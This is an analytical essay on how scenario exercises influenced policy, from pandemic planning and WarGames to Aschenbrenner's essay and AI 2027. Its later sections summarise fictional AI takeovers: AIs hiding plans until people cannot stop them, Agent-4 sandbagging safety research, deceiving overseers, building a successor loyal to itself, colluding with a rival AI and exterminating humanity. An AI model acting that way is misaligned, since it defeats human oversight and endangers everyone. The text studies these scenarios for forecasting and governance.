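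Nobody in government was responsible for acting on Clade X or Event 201, because private organisers ran them and governments had not asked for their advice. Unclear responsibility was also one of the main findings of Crimson Contagion. Still, the lack of a shock seems to be the more basic problem. If each action had been assigned to someone, some of Alice's list would probably have been carried out, but the people responsible for the Cygnus list moved to other work as soon as something more urgent came up.

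### Planning for influenza

Britain's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for a human infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people, and in the other, a new disease other than influenza killed 200. Officials modelled the smaller outbreak on SARS, which reached many countries in 2003 but caused few cases in Britain, and assumed that basic contact tracing would control it. Nobody had written a scenario in which a new disease spread as widely as influenza.

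COVID-19 fell into that gap. For dangerous airborne infections other than influenza, England had commissioned four new treatment centres with eight beds between them, and its testing and tracing systems could handle a few hundred cases. Hallett calls the missing scenario a "fundamental error" and rejects the defence that nobody could have foreseen such a pandemic. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks, and the World Health Organization listed both as research priorities in 2017 and 2018.

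Officials had reasons to plan for influenza. Experts across the Western world ranked it as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who directed the emergencies unit, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything and that her staff could not realistically have prepared several pandemic scenarios. Officials intended to build capabilities for influenza and adapt them to whatever came, an approach described at the time as "ready for flu, ready for anything". An inquiry that follows a coronavirus pandemic is also bound to find fault with a plan for influenza. But some of the criticism predates COVID-19. A 2010 review of the swine flu response recorded unease that people would read a worst-case scenario as a prediction.

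Hancock argued that the 2011 strategy's choice of virus was a smaller mistake than its assumption that Britain could not stop a new virus from spreading. Because of that assumption, the strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Hancock had an obvious interest in blaming a strategy that predated him, and he had left it in place for 18 months, but his argument is a good one. A government that planned to stop influenza would have wanted mass testing, tracing and quarantine, which would also have been useful against COVID-19, while one that planned for a coronavirus but assumed it would infect everyone might have built none of them.

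Cygnus could not correct that assumption, because its scenario began in week seven, too late for its players to try to stop the virus. The exercise did reveal weaknesses that had little to do with influenza, such as the lack of spare capacity in social care, just as Crimson Contagion revealed problems with money and command that would have arisen with any virus. Britain's failure to address those weaknesses can't be blamed on the choice of scenario.

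An exercise that anticipates the right type of virus can still produce the wrong advice. Event 201 featured a coronavirus, but in its scenario every country eventually loses control. One of its recommendations was that countries should maintain travel and trade even in a severe pandemic, and it criticised "unjustified border measures" in past outbreaks. Hallett heard evidence that early border restrictions, together with testing, tracing and quarantine, might contain a coronavirus until a vaccine arrived, and that Taiwan had limited the spread of COVID-19 with such measures.

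A single scenario can therefore test how well an organisation works, and much of what the organisation learns will apply to other emergencies. It is a poor guide to which tools to buy, because that depends on details the scenario's author chose, such as the virus and the starting week. Hallett recommends planning for a wide range of scenarios. Hammond's objection about staff still applies, but a government could partly meet it by changing only the assumption that most of the plan depends on. For Britain, that would have meant adding one scenario in which a pandemic virus could be stopped.

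### The conspiracy theory about Event 201

Conspiracy theorists later claimed that Event 201's organisers had planned the COVID-19 pandemic and used the exercise to rehearse it. There is no evidence for this. The theory drew on facts that the organisers had published themselves: the virus was a coronavirus, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was a co-host, and a senior Chinese official was one of the players. The organisers had also invited about 130 people to watch and streamed the event live, which makes it unlikely that they were rehearsing a crime.

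The fictional virus resembled the one that causes COVID-19 because the designers wanted a plausible virus and modelled theirs largely on SARS, a close relative. Other details differed greatly from the real pandemic. The fictional pandemic started in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The World Health Organization had counted just over 7 million COVID-19 deaths by March 2024, though the true number is likely far higher.

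On 24 January 2020, the organisers responded to the milder question of whether the exercise had predicted the outbreak. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) said that they had modelled a fictional pandemic, had stated explicitly that it was not a prediction, and had used inputs unlike those of the new virus. The exercise's web page now opens with a notice that the scenario and modelling inputs were fictional. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the exercise was a forecast, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes in a plot.

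The damage is hard to measure, but any realistic public scenario carries some risk of this kind. Mock news broadcasts help players take a crisis seriously, but strangers can later share the clips as proof of foreknowledge. Event 201 also recommended that media companies suppress false messages about a pandemic, which must have looked sinister to anyone already suspicious.

Keeping exercises secret also prevents others from learning from them. The Local Government Association learned of Exercise Alice only in autumn 2022, and its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the exercise's discussion of quarantine would have changed local plans. Hallett recommends that, unless national security prevents it, British governments publish a report within three months of every emergency exercise and a plan stating who will do what within six months of the exercise.

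## Films and essays about AI that reached officials before 2025

Writers of stories about AI seldom had the access to officials that organizers of the pandemic exercises had, who could gather them in a room to play through a scenario. Before 2025, the writers' work reached governments through weekend film screenings, a side event at a UN meeting and a long essay posted online. The earliest written accounts of an AI takeover circulated mainly among researchers.

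### Three takeover stories

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known early account of an AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014), without dating its events. In his scenario, an AI becomes good enough at programming to improve itself, hides its plans while it prepares, and strikes once people can no longer stop it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a slower loss of control, also undated, in the essay "What failure looks like" (2019). In the first half of the essay, people give more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. In the second half, systems that have learned to seek influence behave well until some crisis, when many of them fail at once.

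Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) made dated predictions about the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by a volunteer on Kokotajlo's later project, lists some of its mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. The error about chips is worth remembering because the American government acted more than a year before a forecaster with unusually short timelines expected it to.

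Two of the three authors got jobs that brought them closer to policy. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year after the story came out, and the job's limits on publishing delayed the promised sequel about 2027. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano already had a long research record, so the appointment is not evidence that anyone in the department had used the essay to make decisions. Influence of this kind is hard to establish or rule out, since officials may read a book years before they take office and never mention it. We know that Vice President J. D. Vance read *AI 2027* only because Vance said so, though there is better evidence for films that presidents have watched.

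### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war while thinking he is playing a game. Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since childhood, when they came to dinner parties at his parents' house. Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* that he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the release and rang her office the next day to arrange a screening.

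The Reagans watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June, according to the White House log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983). Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence afterwards to ask whether it could really happen. He recalls that the president's doctor said yes, but explained that he meant the hero's trick of working a payphone with the ring from a drinks can, which he had done himself.

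Reagan's diary confirms that he met congressional leaders on 8 June to discuss arms control. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes the meeting, based on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan put down his index cards and recounted the film's plot at length, as nobody else in the room had seen it. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out, and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

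Vessey's answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and assumed that others could do the same to the United States. According to Kaplan, Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos and studies. They ended on 17 September 1984 with directive NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. Latham was its main author, and it gave the NSA a central role in protecting the government's computers as well as its communications.

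The scenario had come from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been trying to get the government's attention. In 1967 he wrote a paper warning that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. When the screenwriters asked him whether a teenager could plausibly reach NORAD's machine by telephone, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Latham, an old friend of Ware's, had already heard the warning from him before it reached Latham again through Hollywood and the president.

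The story is appealing, which gives people who tell it some reason to make it neater than it was. Reagan watched more than 300 films as president, according to the Reagan Library's list, so at least one was likely to be followed by a policy on the same subject by coincidence. His question to a general a few days after the screening is better evidence of influence, but it doesn't explain the fifteen months between the film and the policy.

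*American Cryptology Book IV*, the NSA's internal history, traces the directive to other causes, including Soviet interception of communications inside the United States, poor security at the Moscow embassy, the exposure of the Walker spy ring and concern that someone might penetrate American computers. It also says that National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid pushed for a larger NSA role. Its passage on the directive doesn't mention the film. The Walker case can't have been a cause, because the FBI arrested John Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. The NSA also had little incentive to credit a film when writing about its own powers.

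The agency's case is stronger on what the government had already done before the film. In 1972, a team testing a Defense Intelligence Agency system broke in and took control of it from a remote terminal. The Defense Department set up a Computer Security Center in January 1981, more than two years before the film, and in 1982 an NSA team sent to the Moscow embassy found cipher locks that did not work.

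DeGraffenreid's working group first met on 29 August 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA officer's covering note to the draft the NSA brought, warns that including computers significantly changes the directive's scope. *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, an undated CIA analysis, complains that the draft would make the Pentagon responsible for every word processor in the government. The addition of computers fits the theory that the film mattered, since Reagan had asked about computers, but it also fits the simpler theory that the NSA saw a chance to extend its authority.

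The draft's history that winter counts against a strong role for the film. The CIA's deputy director persuaded the drafters to drop computers and cover only communications, according to papers from the CIA (1983). In February 1984 the agency learned that the NSA had written a new version containing everything the CIA had opposed. If officials had seen the directive as the answer to a question from the president about computers, the CIA would probably have struggled to get computers removed. On the other hand, the new version carried the signature of a National Security Council official, so the White House was at least willing to put computers back in.

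Most likely, the NSA and its allies would have sought a directive like this one anyway, and Reagan's interest made the subject more urgent in the summer of 1983. If so, the film affected the agenda and the timing. There is much less evidence that it changed the content of the decision.

Congress then undid part of it. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to giving a military spy agency authority over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that returned authority over most of them to a civilian standards agency. The film had a more visible role in the debate over the first federal laws against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from it in 1984 while they considered those laws, and described it as a realistic picture of the threat. The screenings are solid evidence that the film reached the agenda,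 though hackers had plenty of other publicity by then.

Very little of this concerned AI. In the film, a break-in is so dangerous because the military has transferred the decision to launch missiles from human officers to the computer. Lasker recalls that the general in charge of NORAD loved the script's message about keeping people in the loop. The directive dealt instead with intruders, a problem that already had advocates, a responsible agency and a draft policy. Weinberg insists that films did not change Reagan's views on nuclear weapons, which he had formed long before.

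### *Slaughterbots* in Geneva

The short film *Slaughterbots* is an advocacy scenario, made to win support for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In it, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. Swarms of the drones then kill politicians and student activists, and nobody can tell who sent them. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that time to act is short.

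*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell presented the film in November 2017 at an event during UN talks in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, hosted the event. The film reached officials much more directly than *WarGames* did, because its backers brought it to the people negotiating about autonomous weapons, who were in Geneva that week.

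Little reaction to the film is documented. Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* reports that Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, said there that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge. Gill may not have been responding to the film, but his remark suggests how he wanted delegates to think about the subject.

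Experts disagreed about how realistic the film was. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the drones were entirely computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand. He claimed that the components existed and that someone could combine them. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the plot depended on several doubtful assumptions. Governments would have to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, fail to develop defences against them and then let terrorists get hold of them in large numbers. Scharre thought that even simple barriers such as nets would stop many of the drones.

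Scharre's criticism again relies on the fact that each added detail makes a scenario less likely. The war in Ukraine has since supported part of each side's case. Both armies have built enormous numbers of small explosive drones, mostly flown by human pilots, and both have hung nets over roads to stop them. Scharre's objections also don't address much of the argument for a ban, because a state could misuse such weapons even if terrorists never got them.

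On 24 November 2017, about ten days after the film was shown, governments agreed to hold ten more days of talks in 2018. The timing is weak evidence that the film influenced them. The decision's wording, reproduced in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), refers to a mandate from the treaty's 2016 review conference. The expert group had also recommended that its work continue, which is usual for such groups.

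The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments decide by consensus, so a film can persuade most of them without producing a ban. If five governments opposed a ban and a film had an independent 50% chance of changing each one's mind, which is a very generous assumption, the chance of persuading all five would be about 3%. In 2023 governments asked the expert group to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the next review conference, in 2026. The talks entered 2026, their ninth year since the film was shown in Geneva, without a treaty.

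### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's AI order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That day, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. The villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had also watched the film and told the reporters that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

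Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed had not gone that far. His remark reads like a joke, and it presupposes that Biden was already worried.

The timing also counts against the stronger claim. The film reached cinemas in July 2023. Reed was running the administration's AI strategy that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, and had invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues to the White House to talk about the risks. In June Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House by the end of July, and the order built on them. Boak and O'Brien also report two cabinet discussions and two meetings of the president's science advisers about AI.

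The order required the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. If the film influenced the order, the labelling provision is the likeliest place, because the Entity imitates a character's voice. Reed explained it differently, saying that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden worried that fraudsters would use cloned voices to cheat older people over the telephone.

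There is good evidence that the film got attention and, if Reed's account is accurate, some evidence that it strengthened an existing belief. The order would almost certainly have been the same without the film. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It is a book-length essay with a dated forecast at its centre. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by

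$$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10$$

each year, and by 10,000 in four years. A similar leap had separated GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, from GPT-4. Another, Aschenbrenner argued, made AI that could do the work of an AI researcher plausible by 2027. Huge numbers of copies would then automate the research itself, and superintelligence could follow within about a year.

In the rest of the essay, Aschenbrenner argued that a country with superintelligence could gain an overwhelming military advantage over one without it, and that American labs were so poorly guarded that China could steal what it needed. He also wrote that controlling such systems was an unsolved problem, which a frantic race could make much worse. He expected the American government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, with a project comparable to the Manhattan Project, and he wanted the United States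 and its allies to win the race.

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations in its annual report. In the first, MeriTalk reported, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and a Pentagon rating that would give their supplies priority.

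The recommendation came five months after the essay, so a connection is plausible. The essay had reached people near power. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, posted about it that September. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how to secure such a programme, calls the essay influential and says it brought the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but also notes that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing the idea for years. The Manhattan Project is the first comparison most Americans make when they want the government to build something quickly, so its appearance in both texts is weak evidence that the essay influenced the recommendation.

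The commission also had its own reasons for the proposal, since its job is to watch for threats from China. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two commissioners, described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal by arguing that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power, an argument that isn't specific to AI. A dated draft, or a commissioner's account of what the staff were reading, would settle how much the essay contributed. The only evidence is the timing and a shared analogy, so the essay may have made the proposal easier to put first on the list, or it may have had no effect.

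The recommendation was advice to Congress, so it put the idea on the agenda but decided nothing. It also gave later writers something to cite. *America's Superintelligence Project* lists it among "growing calls for deeper government involvement" and mentions the essay in the next sentence. Some of those calls may have the same origin, so a count of them could overstate how many are independent.

Aschenbrenner's essay warned about losing control of AI, but the commission's programme was about speed. Readers can accept the essay's claims about timing and military power while discounting its claims about control. The essay also gives readers who care mostly about safety a reason to go faster now, because it argues that a comfortable lead over China would allow the United States to slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe.

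Whether that reasoning works depends on some quantities that the story cannot supply. Suppose that slowing down raises the chance that China gets superintelligence first from 20% to 50%, and that racing raises the chance of losing control of an American system from 5% to 15% (all invented figures). Write $R$ for the harm if China wins and $L$ for the harm from losing control. Racing is better when

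$$0.30\,R > 0.10\,L,$$

that is, when losing control is less than three times as bad as a Chinese victory. An official who thinks of the two as comparable disasters will race. An official who thinks that losing control could kill everyone, and that a Chinese victory would be terrible but survivable, will not.

If China is not racing, slowing down might raise its chance of winning only from 5% to 10%. Racing then makes sense only if losing control is less than half as bad as a Chinese victory, which hardly anyone who took the warning seriously would believe. Critics made roughly this objection, saying that the commission had little evidence that China was racing to AGI. An American crash programme might also persuade China to start its own.

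## How AI 2027 was written and what it claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay, is a forecast in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. It is a month-by-month story with two endings, in one of which AI wipes out the human race in 2030. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the forecast. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the team said it was not recommending a course of action.

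### Fifteen months of drafts

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advises policymakers on AI, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered from October 2024 and spent the least time on the project of the five, but Lifland thinks he probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success by rewriting several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

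The team started from the present and asked what would happen next, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending.

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The exercises are much better evidence for the scenario's politics than for its dates, because they test people's decisions rather than the technology.

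Writing detailed scenarios changed some people's views. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the legal site Lawfare, discusses workshops where participants spent a couple of hours writing their own scenarios. Kokotajlo said that several participants listed the advances they expected soon, left a 15-year gap before superintelligence, and then decided that the gap made no sense. They may have found a real inconsistency in their beliefs. But a decade of delays and disappointing products is also hard to write as a story, so the format itself could push people towards earlier dates.

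Five research supplements accompanied the scenario. They covered the supply of computing power, the date AI would automate coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies.

### From coding agents to a stolen model

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next, and the scenario measures the resulting speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

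| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with research but needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human, in 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI dominates AI research, and the White House notices | 25 |
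| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

If each multiplier holds until the next one in the table, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027, two-thirds of it in August and September. AI 2027 estimates that growth in computing power accounts for about half of AI progress. The multiplier excludes this growth, which continues at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole about five times faster. The takeoff is fast, with superintelligence arriving in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder.

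China starts the scenario well behind the United States. In mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI research into a single effort and to gather chips at a nuclear power plant. Its spies think they can steal a model's weights perhaps once, so its leaders must choose whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. They wait, and the spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, the spies copy 4% of the file from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic, and have the whole model in under two hours. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By August, China's DeepCent is only two months behind.

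Meanwhile, OpenBrain's safety researchers can't tell whether the models have acquired the goals the company wanted. Training rewards Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks. A small part of training rewards honesty, but the process can't distinguish honest statements from ones that merely look honest, except in a few areas where people can check the answers. Agent-4 ends up misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended.

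In September the researchers notice two odd results. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if the model had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Neither result proves that Agent-4 is scheming. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed, so the researchers are somewhat lucky to get the warning on which the rest of the plot depends.

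In AI 2027, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the project. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 advises senior officials by the end of 2027, and within a year it directs factories that make a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to replace both systems with a jointly designed AI, supposedly to keep the peace. All three systems are misaligned.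 In mid-2030, when the new AI no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Progress slows a lot, because Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, down from Agent-4's 70. To compensate, the president transfers most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. A superintelligent successor arrives in April 2028 and turns out to be aligned, although nobody could be sure beforehand. People survive and grow rich, but a small committee of executives and officials controls the AI.

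The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. Lifland told AXRP that they added a second ending for several reasons, including that a single ending would have made the team look more certain than it was. They also tried to write a good outcome that didn't depend on making the AI safe during a delay of only two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't find a believable way for the United States and China to allow a longer delay. This reflects their view of geopolitics and doesn't establish that a longer pause is impossible.

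### Where 2027 came from

The story in AI 2027 was only partly based on forecasts made beforehand, according to Lifland, though a reader of the website could easily assume otherwise. Dean did much of the work on computing power early, and the team used those numbers in the plot. For the AI's goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. It finished the forecasts of timelines and takeoff later, when moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing between milestones, but Lifland said the two forecasts otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

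The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the work began. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had hardly begun to train it for those. Kokotajlo also could not find a benchmark whose trend suggested that AI would take until after 2027 to master it. The timelines supplement relies heavily on different evidence, a measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete. The research nonprofit METR published that measurement in March 2025, weeks before the scenario came out, so it can't have been the original reason for the date.

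By April 2025, the scenario's timeline was faster than any of its authors' median forecasts. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI capabilities had moved to 2028, and the other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, with Lifland's for AGI around 2031. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying.

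In his launch post, Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The scenario's front page called it the authors' "best guess". The two descriptions are compatible if "best guess" refers to the modal year, but few readers would work that out. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

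### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The most thorough technical criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who went through the code of the timelines model. The model predicts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extends METR's measurement of AI time horizons. An AI has a time horizon of one hour if it can reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

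The model starts in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes, at 80% reliability, which takes 4.5 months to double. If every later doubling also takes 4.5 months, growth is exponential. The forecasters also gave substantial weight, 45% in Lifland's case, to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Write $T$ for the first doubling time and $a$ for the reduction. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

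$$t_n = T\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $T/a = 4.5/0.1 = 45$ months. On this curve, AI therefore reaches every time horizon, however long, in less than four years.

Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. These would take 73 months with a constant doubling time and 37 months on the faster curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks lasting 15 *nanoseconds*, a starting point 60 billion times worse, the faster curve would still produce a superhuman coder in 45 months, just eight months later. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and the original model included no uncertainty about the 10% reduction.

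titotal also showed that curves with very different futures fit METR's data about equally well. The second and more complicated version of the model had another problem. Its write-up extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the case for the faster curve had been underdeveloped, but concludes that the curve deserved more weight. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. It also argues that the skills needed for a thousand-year task carry over to a two-thousand-year task better than those for a one-minute task carry over to a two-minute one. These are reasonable arguments for an eventual acceleration, but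 much weaker evidence that it had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

The critic titotal found a mistake in the code for how AI speeds up research, and fixing it pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. After the team made all the fixes that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, plus a few of its own, the median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's parameters. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and called such revisions normal in a young field.

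A 30% chance would still justify a great deal of preparation, but under the corrected model the scenario's date was no longer more likely than not. Kokotajlo's original reasons for choosing 2027 did not come from the model, so the correction did not remove them. This also means that the model had given the date less independent support than many readers supposed.

titotal drew a broader lesson, that people should not base important decisions on models without strong theory or evidence behind them, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that everyone has to guess anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be in demand, and they think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, an outside response, adds that in AI governance it isn't clear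 that plans robust to extreme uncertainty exist. That is a fair challenge to titotal. Still, a flawed model improves on intuition only if people know how flawed it is.

### What a superhuman coder would change

A separate objection concerns the months after March 2027. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, agrees that very good coding agents are coming soon but doubts that they would speed up research as much as the authors expect. AI researchers already have more ideas than they can test because experiments need scarce chips, so faster programming would only add to the experiments waiting to run. The review estimates that a superhuman coder would bring between a 20% and a threefold speed-up.

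The scenario allows for this bottleneck. In it, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold. The disagreement is over how severe the bottleneck is, and the scenario's dates depend heavily on this. By the multipliers in the table, OpenBrain makes about 32 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in the five months from March through July. The same progress would take 11 months at a steady threefold speed-up, and more than two years at a 20% speed-up.

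### Accuracy and persuasion

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the scenario's front page that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not "a recommendation or exhortation". They did hope it would start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that scenarios reach a wide audience and that the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a story than in an abstract argument.

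A forecast can be both accurate and gripping, but each takes different work. Alexander's rewriting made people more likely to finish the story, but it didn't make the events in it more likely. A team concerned only with accuracy might also have preferred several scenarios with different dates, and Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that with unlimited time they would have written a range of them. *AI 2027* is still a forecast rather than an advocacy scenario, since it campaigns for no policy and its authors reject many of the choices made even in the slowdown ending. They do say, however, that slowing down is better than racing, and the two endings make that preference clear.

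Critics worry that so much detail makes the story seem more authoritative than it is. Inference Magazine notes that a single storyline conceals uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval for one of the steps towards a superhuman coder ran from two weeks to 18 months, and his interval for making the coder fast and cheap enough ran from one month to four years. The story gives only one date for the superhuman coder's arrival, March 2027. The supplements include these intervals, but a reader who only glances at the graphs may think the forecast is precise.

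AI 2027's authors argue that claims about the future are usually too vague to check, and that concrete ones let people see years later who was right. The scenario's claim that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its American competitors was specific enough to check, and it soon came into doubt. At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observed that several companies were competing for the lead, and it told a new story in which two rivals are only a month behind.

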